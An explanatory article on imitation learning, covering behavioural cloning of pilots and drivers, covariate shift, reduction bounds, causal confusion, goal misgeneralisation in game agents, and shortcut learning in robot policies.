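# Imitation learning and recovering the decision logic of learned agents

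## Policies, demonstrations and decision logic

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an agent that already does it well. The program is called the learner, and the agent it copies is called the expert (or, in some papers, the "teacher" or "oracle"). An expert can be a person, a planning algorithm or an already trained neural network. Imitation learning is usually used because a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, gives the example of driving, which people can demonstrate but find hard to program by hand. When the expert is an algorithm, the reason is more often speed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, while a network that imitates one has a fixed running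 time.

Some researchers wanted learned policies to be readable as well as effective, because a policy that a person can follow line by line might show how the expert decides. An agent's decision logic is the set of conditions and computations by which it selects its actions. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to infer that logic from a list of the agent's actions.

### A car on a track

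*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses a kart-racing video game in which the learner has to stay on the track by steering from the picture on the screen.

The state is the car's position, heading and speed at one moment. An action is what the driver does at that moment, such as choosing a steering angle. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the car has never entered. Driving with a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the start of the run to the end. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in one run. A demonstration is a record of the states and actions in one of the expert's trajectories. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on these records, with the state as the input and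 the expert's action as the output.

The learner in the game sees an image, which is only a partial view of the state (papers call it an observation). The missing information sometimes causes failures. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly through forest. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one. Most of the theory ignores the distinction and treats whatever the policy sees as the state.

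Some driving is worse than other driving, so each state and action carries a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. To add up the cost of a run, one needs to know how often each state comes up, and that depends on who is driving. Let d_π^t be the probabilities of the various states at step t, given that π has been in control since the start. The average of these over all T steps is the state distribution of π, written d_π. The total cost of the policy is then

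J(π) = T × E[C(s, a)], where s follows d_π and a follows π(s).

The total cost is T times the average cost per step over the states reached by following π itself.

A toy track has two states, centre and edge. At the centre, steering straight keeps the car there, except that one time in 100 a bump throws it to the edge. At the edge, steering inwards returns the car to the centre on the next step, while steering straight leaves it at the edge, except that one time in 50 a bump knocks it back. Each step at the edge incurs a penalty of 1, and steps at the centre incur none. The expert steers straight at the centre and inwards at the edge, so it spends about 1% of its steps at the edge, for a total penalty of about 10 over a run of 1,000 steps. If a policy always steers straight, bumps throw it from the centre to the edge with the same probability per step, but each visit to the edge lasts 50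 steps on average. It spends about 32% of the run there, for a total penalty of about 322.

The learner usually has no access to C, and a demonstration shows what the expert did but not what the alternatives would have cost. The learner therefore minimises a surrogate loss ℓ(s, π), which measures disagreement with the expert. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the policy's action in state s differs from the expert's and 0 if it is the same. For a policy that randomises, the loss is the probability that the two actions differ. Ross and colleagues then ask how far a small surrogate loss limits J, whatever the true cost function is.

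### Why the learner's states differ from the expert's

When scored in the usual way, on recordings of the expert, the fixed-wheel policy matches the expert on 99% of steps, because the expert was at the centre for 99% of its steps and the two policies agree there. Fresh recordings of the same expert would give the same score. When the fixed-wheel policy drives, it disagrees with the expert on about 32% of the steps.

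Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is often close enough to true for sorting photographs, because labelling one photograph does not change the next, but a steering decision changes the next image. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the same is true of robots in general, whose actions shape the sensor data they have to act on. The training states therefore come from d_π*, the state distribution of the expert π*, while the test states come from d_π, the learner's own. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch covariate shift.

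The goal is to find the policy with the lowest average loss over the states it visits itself. Behaviour cloning solves a different and much easier problem, finding the policy with the lowest average loss over the expert's states. Ross and colleagues give two reasons why the first problem is hard. The dynamics of the track are unknown, so the only way to learn about d_π, the distribution of states that π visits, is to let π drive. Changing π also changes this distribution, which makes the optimisation non-convex (it can have poor solutions that look locally best) even when the loss in each state is convex.

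Bagnell's account of the kart game shows that this happens outside toy examples. Linear regression from screen images to steering angles produced a controller that soon drove off the road. Small steering errors took the kart towards the edge of the road, where the images looked unlike nearly everything in the recordings, so further errors became more likely. Neither a weak model nor a lack of data explained the failure, since a linear predictor turned out to be adequate, the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error, and a very large training set did not fix the problem.

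The point still applies to current robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet. The survey also avoids blaming supervised learning itself, which seems right, since a recording with plenty of edge states would have exposed the fixed wheel on the toy track at once.

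### What a reduction promises

Much of the theory of imitation takes the form of reductions. A reduction solves a hard learning problem by calling a solver for an easier one, without looking inside that solver. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues (2005), in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, expressed a reduction's guarantee as a bound on error. If the solver's error on the easy problems is at most ε, the error on the hard problem is at most g(ε), where g is continuous and nondecreasing, with g(0) = 0. So solving the easy problems perfectly also solves the hard one perfectly, and small errors on the easy problems lead to only limited error on the hard one, with the limit depending on g.

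If the car has k = 5 steering angles to choose from and the only available learning algorithm trains yes-or-no predictors, the one-against-all reduction can combine them to choose an angle. It trains one predictor per angle to judge whether that angle is the right one, then picks the angle that got a yes, choosing at random if there is a tie or if no angle got a yes. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on the error: if the yes-or-no predictors have average error ε, the chosen angle is wrong at most (k − 1)ε of the time. With five angles and an average predictor error of 1%, the chosen angle is wrong at most 4% of the time.

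The factor of k − 1 comes from the worst single mistake. If there are five angles, this happens when the predictor for the correct angle wrongly answers no and the other four correctly answer no. One predictor in five has erred, so the average error is 1/5. But the car then picks one of the five angles at random and is wrong with probability 4/5, four times the average error. A false yes is less harmful because two angles tie and a random pick between them is wrong half the time, which is 2.5 times the average error. Training the predictors to favour yes therefore reduces the factor from k − 1 to roughly k/2.

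This kind of guarantee is relative, because it doesn't establish that the easy error can be reduced to 1%. If the images are so ambiguous that no yes-or-no predictor can get its error below 40%, the bound for five angles is 160%, which is uninformative. Splitting a problem can also create a piece that is harder than the whole. For example, if the only input is the car's sideways position and the actions are left, straight and right, a predictor with a single threshold can separate "left" from the rest, and likewise "right", but it can't isolate "straight", which lies between them. Comparing the actions in pairs avoids this problem.

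In imitation learning, driving for T steps at low total cost is harder than predicting the expert's action in a given state. Bounds relating the two typically have the form J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + g(ε), where J is the total cost, ε is the error rate in predicting the expert's action, and g also depends on the horizon T. It matters whose states ε is measured on, because on the toy track a single policy had an error rate of 1% on the expert's states and 32% on its own. It also matters how fast g grows with T. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound that grows with the square of T for training on the expert's states alone.

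### Actions, rules and goals

"Learning from the driver" can mean recovering the driver's actions, rules or goal. The actions can be captured by a policy, perhaps a very large network, that outputs the right steering angle for each state. A rule might be "if the edge is less than a metre away, steer inwards; otherwise hold the wheel straight". The goal can be expressed as a reward function, which scores each state and action, and the driver tries to maximise the total score over the run. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the policy as *how* an expert solves a task and the reward as *why*. Searching for the reward is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined as extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour.

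Knowing the teacher's goal helps when conditions change. If the track ices over, the recorded steering angles may all be wrong, but the goal of staying on the road is still good, and a planner that has the goal and a model of the ice can work out new actions. However, goals are hard to infer from behaviour. Bagnell points out that infinitely many reward functions generally lead to the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any driving optimal. He adds that it is unreasonable to believe that the teacher is an optimal controller for some simple model of the world.

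Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that much everyday behaviour follows scripts such as "wait for the green light, then go". An observer can predict what someone stepping into a crosswalk will do by applying the usual crosswalk script, without inferring where the person is heading. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *RevengeBench* that trying to recover a goal, a reward or a parametric policy (one with a fixed form and adjustable numbers) assumes in advance what kind of mechanism produces the behaviour, when it may instead come from routines, heuristics and exceptions.

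Two programs implement the same policy if they produce the same action in every possible state, but their decision logic can still differ. For example, one might look up the steering angle in an enormous table, while the other computes it from the curvature of the road.

Recordings leave even more open than that, because they never contain every possible state. Give the car a brake, and suppose that every bend on the practice track has a warning board beside it, so that the board and the bend always come into view together. Here are two rules:

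- Brake when a warning board is in view.
- Brake when the road ahead bends.

After a thousand laps, both rules match the driver in every recorded state. On a new track with an unmarked bend, the board rule sends the car into the barrier at full speed. Another thousand practice laps would not help to choose between the rules. A learning algorithm could still prefer one, for example because it is shorter, but that preference would come from the algorithm, not the driver.

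Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that unlimited recordings of an expert determine its policy exactly, but only in the states it visits. Let μ(s) be how often a policy visits state s, ρ(s, a) how often it visits s and takes action a there, and π(a|s) the probability that it picks a in s. Then ρ(s, a) = μ(s) × π(a|s). Where μ(s) is above zero, dividing ρ(s, a) by μ(s) gives π(a|s). Where μ(s) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the value of π(a|s), so any behaviour fits.

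Not knowing what the driver would do in unvisited states does no harm when a lone car stays on the practice track, because an exact copy of the driver never reaches those states either. Bergerault and colleagues show that in games with several players, an opponent can push play into unvisited states, and a copy that matches the expert perfectly on the recorded data can then lose an amount proportional to the effective length of the game. A new track can likewise take the car into states that the driver never visited. Rahmani and colleagues note that targeted interventions help to distinguish mechanisms that the same observations support equally well. For the driver, an easy intervention is to remove one board and check whether the car still brakes.

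## The first behavioural clones: turning a pilot's skill into readable rules

Behaviour cloning began partly as a way to write skills down. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, coined the name (usually "behavioural cloning" in the early papers) and was interested in skills that people have but cannot describe. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) called the control skills of pilots and other operators tacit in this sense. A learning program can still turn a record of what an expert did in each situation into rules. Michie and Camacho regarded the resulting clones as symbolic representations of behaviour that runs below conscious thought.

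In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko distinguishes two aims of cloning. One is to produce a clone that carries out the task reliably, and the other is to produce a transparent clone that makes the operator's skill explicit.

Bratko also describes an experiment on how little of their skill operators can put into words. Eight students learned to balance a simulated pole hinged to a cart, and to bring the cart to the middle of its track, by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. They didn't know what they were controlling, because the screen showed only four bars, one each for the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. Each student had 150 attempts, with the simulation slowed down eightfold. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write their method as a computer program. They wrote several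 programs, typically about 30 lines long, but none could complete the task. A one-line program can do it by pushing in the direction given by the sign of a suitably weighted sum of the four readings. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also paid attention to how long a reading had been moving in one direction, information their programs didn't have.

However, people can describe some parts of a skill. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a flight trainer built by Shiraz. A person watches an autopilot and, when it goes wrong, either writes a new rule or takes the controls and demonstrates. Shiraz's subjects were able to write rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the hardest parts, especially the landing.

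### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, tried cloning on a whole flight. Michie was one of the authors. Three people each flew a simulated Cessna 30 times through the same plan, which had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Stop climbing and hold level flight until the plane is 32,000 feet from where it started.
3. Turn right to a compass heading of about 330 degrees.
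4. At 42,000 feet north of the start, turn left and head back.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend.
7. Land.

The simulator logged an event whenever the pilot changed a control. Each event recorded the control settings together with readings such as altitude, airspeed and the angle of the nose. A flight could produce up to 1,000 events, and the 90 flights produced about 90,000.

A pilot who pulls the stick is reacting to something that happened earlier, so the state at the moment of the pull is the wrong one to learn from. Nobody can tell exactly which earlier moment triggered the reaction. Bain and Sammut put the delay at a second or more for sudden events, while a pilot who anticipates may have prepared the response in advance. Sammut and colleagues settled for a fixed lag, so the simulator kept recent states in a buffer and paired each action with the state from a set time earlier.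 The finished autopilot applied the same lag before moving a control.

They then gave the data to a program that builds decision trees, which are sets of nested tests on the readings with an action at the end of each path. The program built four trees for each stage of the flight, one each for the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. Each pilot's data produced 28 trees in total. Sammut and colleagues built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with small movements of the elevator, so a tree trained on both pilots' data would not describe how either one flies.

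Finally, they pruned the trees, which means cutting off branches near the ends. They started with light pruning, tested the tree in the simulator, and pruned harder until it could no longer control the plane. They wanted the smallest tree that could still fly the plane, because it was the easiest to read.

People had divided the flight into stages for the learning program, and a hand-written program switched from one stage to the next. The trees therefore captured how a pilot moves the controls within a stage, but not how a pilot decides when to turn.

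Bain and Sammut print the take-off rule for the elevator that one pilot's flights produced. Written as a chain of tests, it reads:

```
if elevation > 4:          level pitch
else if airspeed <= 0:     level pitch
else:                      pitch up 5
```

Elevation is the angle of the nose above the horizon, and "pitch up 5" is a large pull on the stick. The autopilot leaves the stick level while the plane stands still, pulls back hard once the plane is moving, and levels the stick again when the elevation passes 4.

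The rule is quick to read but easy to misread as showing that the pilot aims for an elevation of 4. The nose usually ends up at about 11, close to what the pilot achieved, because the lag keeps the stick back for a while after the test result changes. The number 4 describes the pilot only in combination with this delay, which the tree doesn't show.

In the left turn of stage 4, two trees produce a coordinated turn without any link between them. The roller tree banks the plane to the left until the wings have tilted past a set angle. This tilt triggers the elevator tree, which pulls the nose up whenever the wings are tilted, and harder for a steeper tilt. But the original trees were quite complex, and Bain and Sammut had to over-prune them to make them understandable. The normal procedure already pruned each tree as far as it could, so the readable version probably couldn't have flown the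 turn.

### The clean-up effect

The clones sometimes flew better than the pilots they learned from. Michie and colleagues had first noticed this effect in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. Michie and Camacho found it again with a simulated F-16 fighter, which an autopilot made up of 72 separately learned behaviours controlled more tightly than the human pilot had. According to Bratko, the effect occurred occasionally in every domain where researchers tried cloning, including crane control.

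Bain and Sammut's explanation is that any pilot's log contains slips, along with corrections needed only because the pilot was briefly inattentive. These actions follow no consistent pattern, so they end up on small branches of the tree, which pruning removes. The remaining rule reflects what the pilot does most of the time, and the plane flies smoothly.

The effect improves the flying, but it makes it harder to claim that the tree records the pilot's skill. Pruning can remove sensible responses to rare events along with slips, because both appear only a few times in the data. The pilot's corrections are a particular loss because they are the part of the log that shows how to get back on course. A clone without them may fly well only as long as nothing pushes it off course.

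### Large trees and brittle clones

Bain and Sammut write that the early clones' rules were often large and hard to understand, and that the controllers could fail when starting conditions changed or something disturbed the flight.

Written out as program code, the rules for take-off ran to 221 lines and those for landing to 8,542. The landing rules came from 8,428 recorded examples, which is more than one line of code per example. Bain and Sammut note that counting lines of code exaggerates the size of the trees, though by less than a factor of two. Even so, the landing rules had more than one line for every two examples, so they condensed the log very little.

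The clones' brittleness was also serious, and Michie later acknowledged that an earlier report had understated it. Camacho, who had built the F-16 autopilot, likewise wrote with Brazdil in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (2001) that both the 1992 Cessna and 1994 F-16 experiments had produced complex controllers that lacked robustness.

Camacho and Brazdil blame the form of the rules. A tree that maps each situation straight to a control setting has to store a setting for every range of situations, and they doubt that people fly like that. The training flights also had little variety. Bain and Sammut blame the absence of goals, because a clone that doesn't represent what an action is meant to achieve can't choose a sensible one in an unfamiliar situation. Training with added disturbances helped to some extent. The underlying problem is that the learner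 encounters different states from the expert, a mismatch that Ross and Bagnell later formalised in their bound.

### Learning goals separately from actions

Several groups tried to fix this by splitting the problem in two. One set of rules gives the goal at each moment, such as the correct angle for the nose. Another set describes how the controls affect the aircraft. The controller uses both to work out the action.

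Bain and Sammut's version, GRAIL, learns both sets from the pilot's log. One of its goal theories sets the nose high during the climb, lowers the target at about 1,919 feet, and lowers it again just below 2,000 feet, where the plan calls for level flight. The effects rules link elevator settings to the speed at which the nose rises or falls:

| Elevator setting | Change in elevation |
|---|---|
| −0.28 | 3 |
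| −0.19 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 |

If the goal is 1 unit above the present elevation, the controller picks the rule whose effect is closest to 1 and sets the elevator to −0.19. A person can see both what the pilot seems to be aiming for and how the controls achieve it, whereas the take-off tree above combines the two in a single number.

The rules also became much shorter. For take-off, GRAIL needed 65 lines instead of 221 and learned from one flight instead of 30. For landing, it needed 680 lines instead of 8,542 and learned from five flights. However, the landing comparison is not fair, because the older clone could land and the GRAIL clone had not yet done so, though it made a reasonable approach to the runway. Bain and Sammut also expected GRAIL to be more robust, but had not yet shown it.

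Camacho and Brazdil had stronger results on robustness, but for a narrower task. Their clone had to fly a level left turn in a simulated F-16, holding a target altitude, climb rate and bank angle until it reached a final heading. One kind of tree determined whether a control needed to change, and another determined by how much. After each change, the controller waited for the effect to show before correcting again. The clone therefore only had to learn which way to adjust the stick, rather than the right stick position for every situation.

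Camacho flew 90 such turns with random targets and used half of them for training. The clone completed all 90 missions without a crash, and its trees were substantially smaller than those of earlier models. C4.5 and CART are two tree-learning programs, and CART can combine several readings in a single test. On the 45 missions the clone had not trained on, the average distance from the target values was as follows:

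| Pilot | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone with C4.5 trees | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Clone with CART trees | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

The CART clone outperformed its teacher on all three measures, a quantitative example of the clean-up effect. But the missions differed only in their targets, so the experiment didn't test how the clone would handle a manoeuvre absent from its training data.

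In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) built clones that learned goal settings and control skill separately. They represented both as model trees, which have a formula instead of a fixed action at the end of each path. They also corrected for the pilots' reaction times and their anticipation of the next goal. The clones flew a realistic simulator in turbulence and could reuse their manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones.

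A year later, Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, produced rules short enough to remember. Their pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and then landed. The learning program looked only for the direction of each relationship, not its exact size. From some pilots' flights it found two rules for steering:

- The further the next window lies to one side, the more steeply the plane banks towards it.
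- The higher the next window lies, the higher the plane points its nose.

One simple numerical version of these rules sets the desired bank angle to 1.8 times the sideways angle to the window, so a window 10 degrees to the left calls for a bank of 18 degrees to the left. A separate model, fitted to three example flights, predicts how the aircraft will respond over the next second, and a controller chooses the stick position that should bring the aircraft closest to the desired bank. In that model, one unit of sideways stick adds about 2.8 degrees of roll.

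Šuc and colleagues also randomly generated 50 controllers that obeyed the learned rules for an experienced pilot and a few common-sense conditions, such as no banking when the window is straight ahead. Of these, 27 completed the circuit fully or partially. A partial success meant passing through at least five windows, missing the others by less than 100 feet, and landing. They then tested ten fully successful clones on harder versions of the task. All ten completed the circuit at least partially in turbulence. Eight did so on a changed route with a climbing right turn, which none of the recorded flights had contained.

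These rules are far easier to read than 8,542 lines of code, and they work in more situations. They don't cover the whole skill, since people chose which variables the rules should mention, and the rule for airspeed still depended on the position of the runway. They also reveal less about the individual pilot than one might hope, because almost anyone who steers through a window has to bank towards it, and much of the clone's robustness comes from having a goal and a model of the aircraft, which aren't specific to the pilot. Some personal style survived, though. The rule learned from the more experienced pilot also adjusted the nose for the setting of the flaps, which the beginner hadn't used.

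### A clone that works but doesn't act like its operator

A follow-up to Bratko's pole-balancing experiment bears on whether a successful clone reveals how its operator decides. Andrej Zalar, one of the two students who had failed to program their own skill, later ran a learning program on recordings of himself. It produced several working controllers, typically much shorter than his handwritten attempts.

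Bratko compared one of the clones with the recordings and found that it behaved quite differently from Zalar. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps. The clone reversed direction almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as often as he did. It behaved more like the one-line textbook controller. Bratko concluded that the clone, although successful, gave little insight into how Zalar controlled the cart.

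Bratko suspected that the inputs were the problem. Zalar could hardly have been multiplying precise readings by weights while he balanced the pole, but he could see which way it leaned and which way it was turning. Bratko therefore replaced each number with its sign, added the direction of the previous push, and dropped the moments when nothing had changed. This left 400 time points, from which a tree-learning program produced a strategy that a novice could follow. The player keeps pushing left as long as the pole is rotating to the left. If the pole leans left but is swinging back, the player goes on pushing left until it is nearly upright. The same rules apply in mirror image on the right.

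A controller built on this strategy made the pole swing much as Zalar had, and it worked well with new starting positions and changes to the cart and pole. Bratko considered the strategy a likely reconstruction of Zalar's skill. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one operator and a visual comparison of the traces. The tree's predicted action was nearly certain at only 191 of the 400 time points, and at the others it was right 63% to 75% of the time. The tree also did not use the cart's position, although the task was to bring the cart to the middle. Bratko experimented with the simulator and found that reversing the push slightly earlier on one side than on the other makes the cart drift. He added rules for when to use this, so that part of the final strategy is his hypothesis about Zalar and was not learned from him.

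### ALVINN and the neural networks

Over the same years, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University was cloning drivers with a neural network. His system, ALVINN, learned to steer a van from camera images by watching a person drive. Pomerleau also ran into brittleness, because a competent driver stays in the lane and rarely demonstrates how to get back into it. He dealt with this by shifting the recorded images sideways, as if the van had drifted, and pairing each shifted image with the steering that would bring the van back.

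ALVINN could work directly from pictures, which the flight clones could not do with their short list of instrument readings. But its knowledge of driving consisted of a few thousand numerical weights, with no readable rule like the one for take-off. Others soon used networks to imitate pilots too, including Anderson, Draper and Peterson (2000) in *Behavioral Cloning of Student Pilots with Modular Neural Networks*.

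Camacho and Brazdil left neural networks out of their comparison because a network alone gives no comprehensible description of what it has learned. They noted that using one would take a further step, training a decision tree on the network's behaviour once it had mastered the task. Sammut had already tried this step in 1988 on a program that had taught itself to balance a pole.

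## What people need an understanding of a policy for

Michie wanted readable clones to write skills down. People may also want to understand a policy to catch a wrong rule, predict what the policy will do in new situations, prove that it is safe, or justify one of its decisions to the person affected. An explanation that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that sequences get little attention because researchers borrowed their methods from the study of classifiers. Developers, domain experts and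 lay people might all want explanations, but researchers have seldom consulted them. Of the 238 papers clearly within the field, 55 report a user study.

### Teaching a skill

A production planner may know from experience that mixing too many product families in one factory causes bottlenecks, without having stated this as a rule. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to recover such rules from the planner's past decisions, partly to train novices.

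Their method starts from a list of candidate rules, such as "use machine B exactly when machine A's production rate reaches a set level". It assumes that the planner picks the plan x with the lowest value of

c·x − Σ d_r z_r,

where c holds the costs as the planner sees them, z_r is 1 if the plan follows rule r and 0 if not, and d_r is a bonus for following that rule. The method then searches for the costs and bonuses that make the recorded plans as close to optimal as possible. A large bonus marks a rule that the planner breaks only for a large saving. In case studies on shift assignment, production planning and delivery routing, modelling both costs and rules led to better predictions of the decisions.

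Better predictions don't show that a novice can use the rules. A rule for teaching has to be short enough to remember and refer to things the novice can perceive. It doesn't have to describe the expert, so Bratko's simple pole-balancing strategy would make a good lesson even if Zalar had never used it. The natural check is to teach the rules to some novices and compare their performance with that of novices who only practised.

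### Finding a wrong rule behind good scores

The best-known example of a clone with a wrong rule is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One clone learns from a view that includes the dashboard, and another from the same view with the dashboard masked. Both match the recordings closely, but only the clone that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

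A clone that relies on the brake light can predict a driver's braking more accurately than one that watches the road, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames with four stops of 50 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A clone that brakes whenever the light is on gets two frames wrong per stop, the first frame of the stop and the first frame after it, for an error of 0.8%. A clone that watches for pedestrians but starts braking three frames late at each stop gets 12 frames wrong, an error of 1.2%. On the road, the second clone stops slightly late, but the first never stops, because the light it relies on comes on only after it brakes.

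Extra input made this clone worse and, as with the warning boards, more recordings of the same kind would not help. De Haan and colleagues explain that experts often repeat their last action, so anything in the observation that reveals that action also predicts the next one. This correlation holds while the expert is in control but breaks once the clone's own actions switch the light on and off.

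They showed the effect in five control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained two kinds of clone with the same network design on the same demonstrations, but one kind also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the clones had almost no error on held-out recordings. With more demonstrations, the clones without the extra input approached the expert's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had the lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse in play.

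de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving game GTA V. One clone received the car's recent positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues, not Wang and colleagues, attributed this result to causal confusion.

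Statistics on the recordings may fail to separate causes from by-products. In MountainCar, the expert's action depends on the car's position and speed. One of these shares 0.377 bits of information with the action and the other shares 0.707. The previous action, which is irrelevant, shares 0.654. A standard method for finding causes checks whether an input still carries information about the action when the previous state and action are already known. All three figures then drop below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs is a cause. The method fails here because the previous state and action already determine the car's current position and speed.

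The proposed remedy is to experiment. With n inputs, there are 2^n possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train one network to handle all of them, by hiding a random selection of inputs in each training example and giving the network a list of which ones it can see. They then look for the best selection in one of two ways:

- They let the clone act with different selections and compare the total rewards.
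- They ask the expert what to do in states where the selections disagree most, and keep the selection that best matches the answers.

Thirty inputs have about a billion possible subsets. A linear model estimates how much each input contributes, so there is no need to test every subset.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes. When it compared rewards, the clone performed nearly as well as one without the extra input after tens of runs. The version that queried the expert also beat DAgger, a method in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, with far fewer labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to do well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

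The Atari games were harder. The researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat, and querying the expert was ineffective. The method also assumes that causes and by-products are separate inputs. When the researchers blended the three MountainCar inputs, the score after 20 expert queries worsened from −140 to −165. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that this separation is unnecessary, and they adapt the approach to a modern robot-control network. Using the method on real cars remains difficult because comparing the clones' rewards requires letting the bad ones drive.

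### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Agents that learn from reward can pick up a wrong rule too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a loss of skill, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

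Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still handled the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Only the coin ever earned a reward, so the reward function was correct and inspecting it would not have revealed the problem.

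Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese around one corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's range was quite large.

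An agent that scores low in a changed game may have a wrong goal, or it may be unable to play the changed game well. To help distinguish the two, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal. In one game, agents earn rewards for opening chests and need a key for each. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

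### Robots and language models

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a modern version of the dashboard light problem in π0, a large robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. They trained it further on two sets of recordings, one with the camera always at viewpoint A and the instruction always C, and the other with viewpoint B and instruction D. When they then gave instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out instruction C.

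They measure the risk by how strongly viewpoint and task depend on each other in the data, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). For two sets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the measure is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. Even then, the set a recording belongs to can be identified from its viewpoint, so making the sets overlap addresses the problem more directly.

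Their robot experiment supports this. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success in the new pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75 and the shortcut disappeared. More variety can do harm if it is tied to the task. In simulation, they raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but tied each task to its own viewpoint, and success in new pairings fell to zero.

Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, located such errors more precisely. They trained simulated robot arms to move an object into a container, using 100 clean demonstrations per task. In clean scenes, the clones succeeded 98.5% of the time with a fixed container and 99.7% with a movable one. With similar-looking objects and containers nearby, success fell to 39.5% and 14.0%, respectively.

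The arm could still lift and place objects, but it often chose the wrong one. When three other objects had the target's colour, it chose the right one only 39.2% of the time. When it chose correctly, it lifted the object in 93.8% of cases and then placed it correctly in 95.5%. The arm also had trouble when containers matched in shape. Pasting distracting objects into the training images raised overall success to 100% with the fixed container but only 64% with the movable one.

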